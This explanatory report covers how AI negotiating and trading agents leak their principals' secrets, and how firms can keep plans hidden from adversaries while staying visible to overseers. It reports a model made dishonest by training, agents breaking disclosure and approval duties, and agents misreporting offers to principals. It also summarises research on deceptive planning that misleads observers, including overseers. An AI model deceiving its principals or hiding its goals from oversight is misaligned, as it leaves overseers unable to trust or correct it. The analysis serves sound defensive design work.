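Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem with a commercial model. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, cite the company's report on Claude Opus 4.8, according to which training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. Opus 4.7 was also the least honest of the five models in the May tests.

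The newer experiments suggest that whether information helps the seller depends on who makes the offer. Erdogan and colleagues found that exact information increased the seller's gain with all ten models when the seller could make one offer and the buyer could only accept or refuse. The same information gave the seller no advantage with nine of the models when the buyer made the offer. In a separate auction test with four models, exact information about the other traders increased the informed side's share, as theory predicts.

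How much an agent gains from private information also depends on who made its model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. When two copies of the same model bargained, the informed buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the strongest never did.

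The advantage of being uninformed will therefore probably shrink as developers train agents to bargain. A seller doesn't need a capable agent to exploit a known ceiling, because ordinary software can quote 9.50 and refuse to go lower. Because the ceiling rarely changes, disclosing it to a weak agent today could also help a stronger one later. The firm should keep its ceiling from sellers despite the May result.

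### How often agents give the limit away

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which an agent bargains on someone's behalf over refunds, bills, second-hand goods and the like. Across 17 open-weight models, each tested on 1,435 scenarios, agents stated the person's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

One agent was disputing an internet bill, and the company had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if they couldn't agree "at or above $145". The company gave it $145. The agent ran on one of the two models that disclosed limits least often.

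Liu also measured how much an agent loses by including such a sentence. The other side was a program that offered exactly the disclosed limit and then wouldn't move. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret averaged 70% of the best gain it could have achieved while following its instructions. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent gained nothing. The same change lowered the results of two language models by about 30 percentage points in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and where they reached a deal both with and without the added sentence. These losses are close to a worst case, since many current models don't exploit a disclosed limit so consistently.

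Telling an agent to keep something private helps only somewhat. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three to seven agents tasks that required them to reach an agreement while protecting private information. With explicit instructions about what to protect, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Without those instructions, the figures were 35.1% and 56.0%. Most of the leaks were hints. These are 2025 models, but Liu's results show that the problem persists in newer open models.

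An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to discuss almost anything, but then it isn't much use. Li and Shi therefore counted both leaks and unnecessary refusals in PrincipalBench, their test of whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent. Nine of the 13 models had overall failure rates below 20%, while three failed 54% to 75% of the time, mainly by refusing legitimate requests. On new test cases, the nine leaked in 18% of conversations and refused a legitimate request in 9%, while the three leaked in 1% and refused in 82%.

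Their test also covers remarks that weaken the principal's position without revealing a number. An agent selling a car might say that the owner "seems pretty motivated". The buying agent would make a similar mistake by mentioning the hospital contract. Li and Shi advise agents to refuse in general terms, because "I can't discuss that" reveals less than naming the subject.

Their instructions reduced leaks and other breaches when Liu tried them on Qwen3.5-9B, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Software that blocked unauthorised agreements didn't check the messages, so it didn't stop the model from disclosing its limit. A filter on outgoing messages could catch "9.50", but it might miss "a bit under ten dollars".

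### Offers that point to the limit

An agent can also reveal its limit through the size of its concessions. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an insurance buyer whose secret budget is 3,000 dollars. Her agent offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If each later increase were again 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at

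2,600 + 250 / (1 − 0.4) = 3,017.

The other side has found the budget to within 20 dollars without asking about it.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. Programs trained on earlier negotiations estimated the budget to within about 300 dollars in 82% to 83% of cases. Adding random variation to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, reduced that rate to between 32% and 40%. It also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4% and made them about 43% longer.

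The high success rate isn't surprising, because the simulated buyers followed a formula that ended at the budget, and the main test had only three rounds. Buyers that are language models may be less predictable, but a real seller can also choose its own offers to see how the buyer responds, whereas the observer could only watch.

Random variation also doesn't fully hide the true budget. In the simulation, no offer could exceed it, so an observer who saw several offers stop at the same figure could guess why. Rani suggests using a higher, public cap instead, but then the buying agent might offer more than the firm is willing to pay. It would be safer to aim for a target based on market prices, such as 8.90. The concessions would then point to 8.90, while the firm could still pay 9.50.

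### What the agent should tell the principal

The agent doesn't need to know the ceiling to bargain. In Liu's tests, the agent had one price it could accept alone and a worse one it could accept only with permission, which it requested through a private channel. The buying agent could be given only the first figure, say 8.90, while the approval software held the 9.50 ceiling. The agent then couldn't reveal the ceiling in a message or a reasoning trace.

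This would still leave some clues. A seller who offered 9.40 and got a yes after a pause would learn that the firm could pay at least that much. Liu's agents knew both figures, so the tests don't show how well an agent would bargain if it knew only one of them.

The firm can withhold its reasons too. The agent needs a delivery date, but it doesn't need to know about the hospital contract. In Liang and Xu's experiments, how patient each side was told to be accounted for 90% of the differences in shares that the design could explain, and both sides knew these settings. A firm that tells its agent to act patiently may gain less if the seller has learned about the deadline elsewhere.

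The principal, by contrast, should see everything that matters to the decision, preferably without relying on the agent's summary. Liu found that agents sometimes asked permission to accept an amount the other side hadn't offered. This happened in 27% of negotiations with the model gpt-oss-20b and in at most 7% with the others. Some of these requests may have been about counteroffers, but a principal could easily misunderstand them.

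Agents also lost track of changes. After the principal tightened the limit during a negotiation, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit. Overall, 48% of agreements broke at least one of the agent's duties, such as keeping secrets or getting permission, so a completed deal was weak evidence that the agent had done its job.

The firm's software should attach the seller's actual offer to each approval request so that the person approving the purchase can compare it with the agent's explanation. The software should also check the current limit again before paying.

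### What to tell a mediator

A mediator could use both sides' limits to propose a deal without showing either side the other's limit. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of their two-good exchanges. A third copy of the model proposed an exchange meant to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it.

When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values. Precise information was therefore most useful to someone who wasn't trying to win a larger share. With only rankings or less information, direct negotiation beat mediation because the agents could learn from each other's offers.

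However, the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would probably have to ask the agents, and they could lie. Suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits that the firm and seller B report. Honest reports of 9.50 and 8.10 give a price of 8.80. If the firm reports 8.80 instead, the price falls to 8.45, which saves it 700 dollars on the order. But if B also lies and reports 8.90, the mediator finds no possible deal. Adding an AI mediator doesn't remove this problem, which Myerson and Satterthwaite described.

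Splitting the difference can also reveal each side's limit to the other afterwards. If B honestly reported a limit of 8.10 and the mediator chose 8.80, B can double the price and subtract its own limit to get the other side's, 9.50. For a monthly purchase, that is almost as bad as telling B the limit directly.

A fixed price reveals less. The mediator could propose 8.80, a figure from a public price index, and ask each side to answer yes or no. A yes from the firm would show only that its limit was at least 8.80. The firm might miss some worthwhile deals, but its exact limit would still be private when it bargains again next month. It should also check who pays the mediator, since a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale benefits from higher prices.

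### When announcing a limit makes it stronger

Sometimes a bargainer gains by announcing a limit and making it hard to change. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic account of such commitments. For example, union leaders might publicly promise to resign rather than accept less than a certain pay rise. Their loss of flexibility helps them if the employer believes the promise and would rather pay than face a strike.

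An agent can serve the same purpose if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. The firm could set its payment software to refuse anything above 8.50 until next month and show sellers that setting. The firm's effective limit would then be 8.50 for now, and the 9.50 would stay secret.

Choosing the figure is a gamble. Suppose the firm thinks B's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere between 7.50 and 9.50. A commitment to pay no more than p gives the firm an expected gain per filter of

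(9.50 − p) × (p − 7.50) / 2.

The best choice is 8.50, with an expected gain of 50 cents, but half of the possible deals then fail. This is the fan-unit example with the roles reversed, because a firm commitment works like a final offer. A seller who would have accepted 8.00 also learns from the commitment to ask for 8.50.

The seller has to understand the commitment and believe it. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) finds that when two players both make claims, each does better when the other can observe their claims more precisely, and that less precise observation makes conflict more likely. A statement such as "my budget is very tight" is therefore a poor commitment. It is vague, and every buyer has a reason to say it. The seller would need proof that the payment software enforces the limit.

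The seller can also commit. If B's software refuses to sell below 8.90 and the firm's refuses to pay above 8.50, they can't trade, even though both would have accepted 8.80. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models commitments that get their strength from the cost of backing down. In the model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, but other outcomes involve delay.

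If a manager can raise the price limit whenever a deal is about to fail, the seller has good reason to wait. The firm can let overseers stop any purchase at any time but bar them from raising the limit before an agreed date. This keeps the protection of a veto without weakening the firm's commitment to refuse a high price. However, if every seller asks for more than 8.50, the hospital's filters may arrive late.

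### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a kind of commitment that seems well suited to software. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action on the player's behalf. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own.

Suppose the firm and B can each report their limit honestly or exaggerate, with these gains per filter:

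| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is honest | 0.70 each | Firm 0.30, B 1.10 |
| The firm exaggerates | Firm 1.10, B 0.30 | 0.35 each, because half of the deals fail |

Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other side does, so both exaggerate and get 0.35. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side instead submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, report honestly. Otherwise, exaggerate." Both programs then report honestly, and each side gets 0.70. If B submits a different program, the firm's program exaggerates and B gets at most 0.35. Revealing the plan makes cooperation possible because each side can make its honesty depend on the other's code.

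Requiring identical text is fragile because an extra space or a different variable name would end the cooperation, even if the two programs did the same thing. Later researchers have proposed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or that simulate its behaviour. These can recognise a cooperative program written differently, but only if its code is simple enough to analyse or run.

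Reading the code also doesn't settle who should get more. B could submit a program that demands 1.00 of the 1.40 and refuses any other split. The firm would do better to accept 0.40 than to get nothing. Many divisions can be stable, so the two sides may end up bargaining over which programs to submit.

Private information is harder to handle. The firm's program may be written to report "the limit stored in the budget file", but B can't tell from the code whether the file contains the firm's real limit. If the firm opens the file to prove that it does, B learns the limit and can use it next month. B also needs evidence that the program it read is the one the firm will run.

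Language models add another obstacle, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behavior from its code and weights. The firm could instead publish a short, ordinary program that sets the price from public figures, for example by offering 3% below B's list price for orders of at least 2,000 filters. Both sides could check that rule without seeing the model, its reasoning or the firm's ceiling.

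## When the agent's actions give the plan away

A seller can watch what a buying agent does without reading anything it writes. A bot on the Base blockchain anticipated trades that came every two minutes. An agent's reply times can depend on a secret, and a buyer's offers can stop rising when they reach its budget. Observers can often infer much more than this from ordinary actions.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tests what an internet provider could infer from the sites an agent visits, without seeing the pages or the search terms. The research agents in the study visit 70 to 140 sites for a single question. The researchers ran such agents on their own questions, gave a language model five of those questions with the resulting lists of sites, and asked it to reconstruct the question behind a new list. On a scale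 from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching what the user wanted to do and 0.74 for matching the subject area, but only 0.42 when a judge model compared the complete questions. A provider watching the firm's agent would therefore probably learn that it was comparing filter suppliers, but not that its ceiling was 9.50.

Running five decoy questions alongside the real one cut the first score from 0.77 to 0.57. Limiting the trace to a tenth of the sites cut it to 0.61 with almost no effect on the quality of the agent's reports, so most of the extra visits revealed information without improving the reports. A virtual private network would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the company that runs the network could then see them.

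### Working backwards from actions to a goal

Researchers call this kind of inference goal recognition. The observer starts with a list of goals the agent might have and asks which of them best explains the actions seen so far. In a widely used method from Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, the observer calculates two costs for each goal: the cheapest way to reach it that includes the observed actions, and the cheapest way that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the probability of seeing those actions from an agent with that goal is

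1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

The constant β expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid wasted effort. The observer then combines these probabilities with how likely each goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose an observer thinks the buying agent is equally likely to buy from seller B or seller C, then sees it download B's delivery terms. Buying from B takes five steps with the download and six without it, because the agent would otherwise have to ask for the terms and wait, so Δ is −1. Buying from C takes six steps with the download and four without it, so Δ is 2. With β set to 1, the probability of the download is 0.73 if the agent plans to buy from B and 0.12 if it plans to buy from C. The observer should now be 86% confident that the agent will buy from B.

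The goals of agents that waste little effort are easy to infer. In Ramírez and Geffner's tests on delivery planning, with ten possible goals, their method ranked the true goal first every time from 30% of the actions, nearly always with no other goal tied.

An adversary no longer needs specialised software to infer an agent's goal from its actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of each planning problem, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions. They compared the models with a classical program that counts how many of the steps required for each goal have already happened. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

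| Share of actions seen | Classical program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, looks best when few actions are visible, partly because it guessed more goals. When shown 10% of the actions, it named almost five goals on average, while the classical program named 1.3. Seeing more actions hardly helped GPT-4o. But GPT-OSS-20B's results show that a seller with a free model and a good record of the agent's actions could usually identify its goal. The seller would still have to think of the right goal, whereas the researchers supplied a list of possible goals.

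### Planning to be clear or ambiguous

An agent can also use goal recognition in reverse, choosing actions that reveal its goal to an observer or hide it. A robot about to build a chair can pick up the seat first, which makes its goal obvious, or the legs, which could also be for a table. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) formalized this as a planning problem in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*.

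The agent has one true goal among n candidates. The observer doesn't see the agent's actions directly. Each action produces an observation, and several different actions can produce the same one. The observer keeps a belief, which is the set of all situations that fit the observations so far, and updates it after each new one:

new belief = every situation the agent could have reached from the old belief by an action that produces this observation.

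A plan that achieves the true goal is *k-ambiguous* if the observer still considers at least k of the candidate goals possible at the end, and *j-legible* if the observer considers at most j possible. With ten candidates, a 5-ambiguous plan leaves the observer with five or more, and a 1-legible plan leaves only the true one.

The paper also covers the case where the observer knows the goal and wants to work out the agent's next step. The agent then looks for a plan in which what the observer sees fits several sufficiently different routes to the same goal. This is closer to the firm's problem with front-runners, who may already know that the firm buys filters every month and only need to know when it will swap the money.

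Ambiguous plans usually take extra work. In one of the paper's block-stacking examples, the shortest plan took 6 actions and the ambiguous plan took 12, because the agent kept moving blocks around after reaching its goal. Across the block-stacking tests, ambiguous plans averaged 9.3 observations and legible ones 6.9. In two of the test settings, 4 of 25 legibility problems had no solution, so the agent could not always make itself clear.

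These definitions guarantee less than they might seem to. They are based on the number of goals that remain possible, however unlikely those goals are. If the firm buys filters in nine months out of ten, a plan that is also consistent with buying fans hides little. The definitions also apply to the observer's belief at the end of the plan, while a front-runner acts in the middle of it. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the ambiguity can also fail if the adversary has access to the planning process. An adversary with a copy of the planner could run it for every candidate goal and see which one produces the observed actions. To counter this, they suggest adding random noise to the planner's choices.

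### A friend and an enemy watching at once

The firm wants its overseers to understand what the agent is doing and its adversaries not to. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, study an agent that a friendly and a hostile observer watch at the same time. They score a plan by

(goals the hostile observer thinks possible − goals the friendly observer thinks possible) / (n − 1).

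The score is 1 when the friend knows the goal and the enemy hasn't ruled any out, and 0 when both are left with the same number of possible goals.

Suppose the buying agent chooses to order from B rather than C or D. All three sellers quoted the same price and take payment through the same processor. Anyone can read the payment on the blockchain, including an order number that looks random. The firm's overseer may have a private list that matches order numbers to sellers.

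| What the agent does | Hostile observer's list | Overseer's list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays B's own account, which everyone recognises | B | B | 0 |
| Pays the processor; nobody has the list of order numbers | B, C, D | B, C, D | 0 |
| Pays the processor; both have the list | B | B | 0 |
| Pays the processor; only the overseer has the list | B, C, D | B | 1 |

Only the last arrangement separates the two observers, and the payment itself is the same as in the two rows above it. No cleverer choice of actions would have helped in those rows. In a footnote, Kulkarni and colleagues remark that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensors. The general result takes four steps to prove:

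1. Before the agent acts, the two observers know the same things, so they have the same belief.
2. After each action they receive the same observation. They apply the same reasoning to the same belief, so their new beliefs are also the same.
3. Repeating this for every action gives them the same final belief, and therefore the same list of possible goals, whatever the plan was.
4. A plan that is clear to the overseer leaves one goal on the list. A plan that is ambiguous to the adversary leaves at least two. One list can't have both lengths.

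The same argument works if the observers assign probabilities to goals instead of listing them, since observers who start with the same probabilities and see the same evidence reach the same answer. Randomizing the agent's actions doesn't help either, because both observers see which action it takes.

The difference between the observers also has to favour the overseer. If the adversary sees and knows everything the overseer does, and more, the overseer can rule out only goals that the adversary can also rule out, so the score is zero or negative. A manager is in this position if all of an agent's payments are public but the manager gets only a weekly summary.

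The firm should rely on the overseer seeing evidence that an adversary doesn't, seeing it sooner, or already knowing something the adversary doesn't, such as the list of order numbers or the key to an encrypted message. The overseer could in principle also reason better from the same evidence, but the firm shouldn't count on that, because an adversary can buy the same computers and download the same models.

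Even with such a difference, good plans can be hard to find. The 2019 experiments covered six planning domains with 30 problems each. On a grid, for example, the hostile observer could only tell vertical moves from horizontal ones, and the friendly observer could only tell moves north or east from moves south or west. An exact method found the best plans for a given length in the three simpler domains but couldn't run on the other three. A faster search averaged scores of 0.26 for stacking blocks, 0.24 for logistics and 0.36 for assigning drivers to trucks. It stopped at the first plan that met a minimum standard, so better plans may have existed, but it still did better than methods that planned for only one of the two observers.

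*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book from the same research group, repeats the 2019 paper's warning that an agent may have to be less clear to its friends to confuse its enemies. Other later work has replaced lists of goals with probabilities. *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* (2024) deals with actions whose results are uncertain, and *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that its method for hiding information can also be reversed to make an agent as transparent as possible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) represents an observer by deleting from the record whatever that observer can't see. The firm could make two versions of its agent's log this way, one for a seller and one for an overseer, and compare a goal recogniser's output for each.

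The seller's version may not stay accurate, though. Both of Kulkarni's papers assume that the agent knows what its observers can see, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) points out that earlier research on goal recognition assumed an observer who can't move to get a better view. A real seller could place a small order through the same processor to learn how it assigns order numbers.

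An agent can also try to mislead its observers. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated agents that led an adversary to false conclusions about the agents' aims while achieving at least 98% of the best possible result. An overseer who judges the agent by the same behaviour and knows no more than the adversary will be misled too. Tricks can also stop working once people expect them. The hiding scenarios in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) assume that the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her.

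### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Randomness can protect a plan even from an adversary who knows exactly how the agent chooses. Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites each night. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 at the first site and 1 at the second, and an attack on the guarded site fails. If the guard always protects the first site, the attacker goes to the second and the loss is 1 every night.

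If the guard protects the first site with probability p, an attack there causes an expected loss of 3 × (1 − p), and an attack on the second site causes an expected loss of p. The attacker will choose the site with the larger expected loss, so the guard does best by making the two equal, which happens at p = 3/4. The expected loss is then 0.75 at either site, and making the odds public doesn't increase it.

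However, an attacker who knows the result of the nightly draw goes to the other site, and the expected loss rises to (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 3) = 1.5.

| What the attacker knows | Guard always protects the first site | Guard protects it with probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rule | 1 | 0.75 |
| The rule and tonight's choice | 1 | 1.5 |

So a random rule whose draws leak is worse than a fixed one. If the attacker learns the draw on a fraction q of nights, and the guard doesn't know which, the expected loss under the random rule is 0.75 × (1 + q). Odds of 3/4 are the best choice until q reaches one third, where the expected loss is 1. Above that, the guard should stay at the first site.

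Security services have used the idea to randomise police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and to assign US air marshals to flights, as described in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014). Both systems were designed on the assumption that attackers will study the odds before acting. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these problems, the best odds to commit to in public are also a sound choice if the attacker never learns them. The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once.

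Most such models assume that attackers know the probabilities but can't see any part of the day's random assignment of patrols. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows what happens when part of that assignment leaks. In its example, two patrols protect four targets, and the defender breaks even on average if nothing leaks. The paper then considers an attacker who learns each day whether target 1 has a patrol.

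If the defender always protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, an attacker who sees whether target 1 is protected can work out the whole schedule, and the defender loses 4/3 on average. Mixing the pairs more thoroughly, with the same odds for each target, reduces the loss to 8/9. The best schedule puts a patrol on target 1 every day and randomises only the other patrol. The attacker then learns nothing from looking at target 1, and the loss falls to 1/3.

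For an agent, this suggests keeping the visible parts of its behaviour constant and randomising the parts that outsiders can't see in advance. It should also make each random choice independently of the others. If the buying agent always uses a certain exchange for large swaps, anyone who sees it preparing to use that exchange also learns the size of the swap.

### Trading agents that repeat themselves

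Trading software follows rules more consistently than people do, so its next trade is easier to predict. Ye and colleagues point out that an agent that checks prices at fixed intervals, trades when a gap exceeds a fixed threshold and always trades the same amount will eventually reveal all three numbers through its past trades. An attacker who has learned them can predict the next order without seeing it.

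Their finding that moderate randomness cut exposure by more than half comes from a simulation. The agent traded about once every ten periods, about $10,000 at a time. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to its timing, trade size and choice of blockchains. A simulated attacker looked at the last 20 trades, used the median to predict when the next would come, and guessed that it would take the most common route. The table shows how often the attacker was right, averaged over 30 trials.

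| Level of randomness | Time | Route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

Ye and colleagues recommend a level between 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the attacker's chance of predicting both by 46% to 71%, and by more than half across most of that range. These figures measure how often the attacker predicts correctly, not how much money is lost to attackers. The claim that protection reduces profit only slightly rests on the paper's own model of the trade-off, and no real attacker took part.

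The simulated attacker was also weak. It ignored market prices, which the paper's agents use to decide when to trade. An attacker who modelled that decision could probably do better than one who takes a median. On the other hand, the table leaves out trade size, which an attacker also needs. In the paper's formula, the cost of varying the size grows with the square of the variation, so small variations cost little, but doubling the variation quadruples the cost.

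Randomising the time of a swap doesn't hide it if a bridge transfer reveals it first. In *The Walls Have Ears*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found such leaks in two bridges that can move a user's money to another blockchain and swap it there in one operation. The blockchain the money leaves publishes a message that can include the exact pool, direction, amount and slippage tolerance of the swap, so an attacker can buy ahead of it with little guesswork.

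In data from late 2022 to April 2026, Li and colleagues detected 19,390 such attacks, which made a total of about 560,000 dollars in profit. Ordinary sandwich attacks on the same transactions made about 6,500 dollars. Ye and colleagues cite a much larger figure of 5.27 million from this research, but the current version of the paper gives the 560,000 figure. That figure is also approximate, because the researchers looked for trades in a suspicious order and some will have been coincidences.

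In 79.6% of 1,461 suspected attacks on swaps that ended on Ethereum, the victim's swap had reached Ethereum through a private channel. This shows that private channels don't stop this kind of attack, though not that they attract it. An encrypted mempool on the second blockchain would have the same weakness.

Li and colleagues suggest that bridges should reveal less in the first message. It could state only which tokens the user wants to exchange and how much, leaving the choice of pool until the money arrives. The attacker would then have to guess where to buy. Even without this change, the firm could move the same amount across on the first of every month, whatever it plans to buy, and let the agent choose the time of the swap later. The transfer would then reveal as little about the next trade as the permanent patrol on target 1 reveals about the other patrol.

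### What randomness costs an overseer

Overseers also rely on the agent's habits, which help them detect theft. If the buying agent always swaps 17,600 dollars on the 25th, and an intruder makes it swap 18,900 on the 19th and steals the difference, even a crude alarm will go off. But if the agent normally picks any day from the 16th to the 25th and any amount from 17,600 to 19,000, the same swap looks ordinary. The overseer can either widen the alarm's limits and miss thefts, or keep them narrow and investigate many legitimate trades.

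Decoy searches have a similar drawback. An overseer reading the agent's log has to work out which searches were for the purchase and which were meant to confuse the internet provider.

The two-observer result suggests a way around this problem, which is to let the overseer make the random draw. The firm's checking service could pick the date and amount, say 18,150 on the 23rd, and refuse to sign anything else. The service could then predict the agent's action exactly and set its alarm to go off at any departure, while outsiders would still find the agent unpredictable. The service should tell the agent only when the time comes, so that the agent can't reveal the date beforehand in a reasoning trace or a careless message.

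This arrangement also makes the agent easier to audit than if it made its own random choices. An agent that makes its own draws can explain almost any single decision as chance, and an auditor would need a long record to prove otherwise. For example, the guard who should protect the first site three nights in four will protect it on nine nights out of twelve on average, but an honest guard will protect it on seven or fewer about 16% of the time. With a record of each draw, the auditor can check every night separately, and an investigator can reconstruct what the agent should have done on the night of an incident.

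But the firm now has to keep the draw secret, and the guard example shows that leaking it often enough is worse than never randomising. The firm should make each draw as late as it can and show it to very few people. It should also use a fresh draw every time, so that an auditor can publish old draws without revealing the next one.

The firm can usefully vary the time, size and route of a swap as far as the delivery date and the invoice allow. The spending limit, the list of approved accounts and the checks before each payment should work the same way every time, so that an overseer can notice any deviation at once.

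## Choosing a channel that only overseers can read, and testing it

The firm's checking service can schedule or veto a swap because it holds the budget, the list of approved accounts and the next random draw. A seller who got into the service's records would have all of these too. For everything the agent discloses, the firm has to decide who can open it and how to detect a leak.

### Five questions to ask about each item

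1. Who would act differently after reading it? The manager who can cancel the purchase needs the seller's name and the total. The courier needs the address. If nobody would act on an item, the agent shouldn't send it to anyone.
2. Do they need it before the action or afterwards? Someone with a veto needs it before. An auditor can nearly always wait until the firm has swapped the money and paid the seller.
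3. How precisely do they need it? Software that enforces the budget needs the exact payment, but a finance director comparing one quarter with another can work from totals.
4. How quickly does it lose its value to an adversary? For the swap this takes seconds, and for the price ceiling it may take a year.
5. Would a proof do instead? An auditor who wants to know whether the agent stayed under its ceiling needs a yes or a no, and can do without the number.

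Most outsiders see only part of what an agent does, which makes it easier to find a channel that only overseers can read. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool knows only what the agent sends to that tool. The exchange sees the swap but not the filter order, and the firm can keep it that way by leaving the order number out of the swap.

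If the firm runs the agent on its own computers, no deployer sees everything, so the firm has to do its own monitoring and logging. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank or another outside service could then ask for proof of that monitoring before dealing with the agent.

### Ways to confine a disclosure

| Means | What the reader gets | What the firm has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access-controlled log | The full record | The administrator, every approved reader and the software that checks who they are |
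| Delayed release | The full record, later | That nobody opens it early, and that the information has gone stale by then |
| Aggregates | Totals or averages | That nobody can work back to a single purchase |
| Commitment opened later | A code now, the content afterwards | The cryptography, and that the agent can't choose which codes to open |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer to one question | The proof system, and that it was the right question |
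| Trusted hardware | The output of a program that reads everything | The chip maker, the program and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Split key | The full record, once enough key holders agree | That few holders collude and enough of them answer |

Aggregates fail most easily. If the firm reports spending 140,800 dollars on filters over eight months, and then 158,400 over nine, anyone can subtract to find that the ninth month's purchase cost 17,600. A reader who knows that the order was for 2,000 filters can then work out that each one cost 8.80 dollars.

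A commitment lets an auditor check later that the agent didn't rewrite its plan to fit what happened. Before acting, the agent's software publishes

code = H(plan ‖ r),

where H is again a hash function and r is a long random number. Afterwards it gives the auditor the plan and r, and the auditor recalculates the code. The random number matters because many plans are easy to guess. There are only 1,000 prices in whole cents up to 10 dollars, and without r a seller could calculate the code for every one of them almost instantly.

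An agent could still cheat by publishing ten codes for ten different plans and opening only the one that makes it look good. To prevent this, the software should number the codes, allow one per purchase, and make the agent open all of them. Even then, the auditor reads the plan too late to stop it, so the firm also needs someone who can read the plan beforehand and veto it.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. For the statement "the price was no higher than the ceiling", it could work like this:

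1. The firm publishes a commitment to its ceiling, 950 cents, of a kind that allows arithmetic while it stays closed.
2. The price was 880 cents. The auditor subtracts 880 from the closed commitment and gets a closed commitment to the difference, without learning that the difference is 70.
3. The firm's software commits separately to the binary digits of 70, which are 1000110. It proves that each one is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the difference. A negative difference would need far more digits than the proof allows.

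The proof shows the auditor that the agent kept to the ceiling, but not that the ceiling was sensible or that the filters arrived. The firm should also be careful about who learns the result. A seller who could name a price and see whether the proof succeeds would find the ceiling among 1,000 possible prices in ten attempts, by halving the range each time.

Proofs about a payment take little computing time, unlike proofs about a language model's reasoning. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, and the best commercial models are probably much larger. For now, the firm can use proofs for its spending rules but needs another method for the reasoning trace.

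Trusted hardware is the more practical choice for the trace. The processor runs a program in memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and it signs a statement identifying the program. A monitor inside could read the whole trace and send out only alerts. WhatsApp introduced a service of this type in 2025 to summarise messages without letting its parent company, Meta, read them. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

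The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. A remote attacker can't do this, but the company that owns the machine room can. That matters if the deployer owns the machine room, because the deployer is one of the parties the firm may want to keep out.

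Splitting the key among several holders, as threshold decryption does for pending orders, prevents any one careless holder from exposing a stored record. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking their share and a 5% chance of being unreachable when an investigator needs that share.

| Who has to take part | Chance that a thief can open the record | Chance that an investigator can't |
|---|---|---|
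| The only holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

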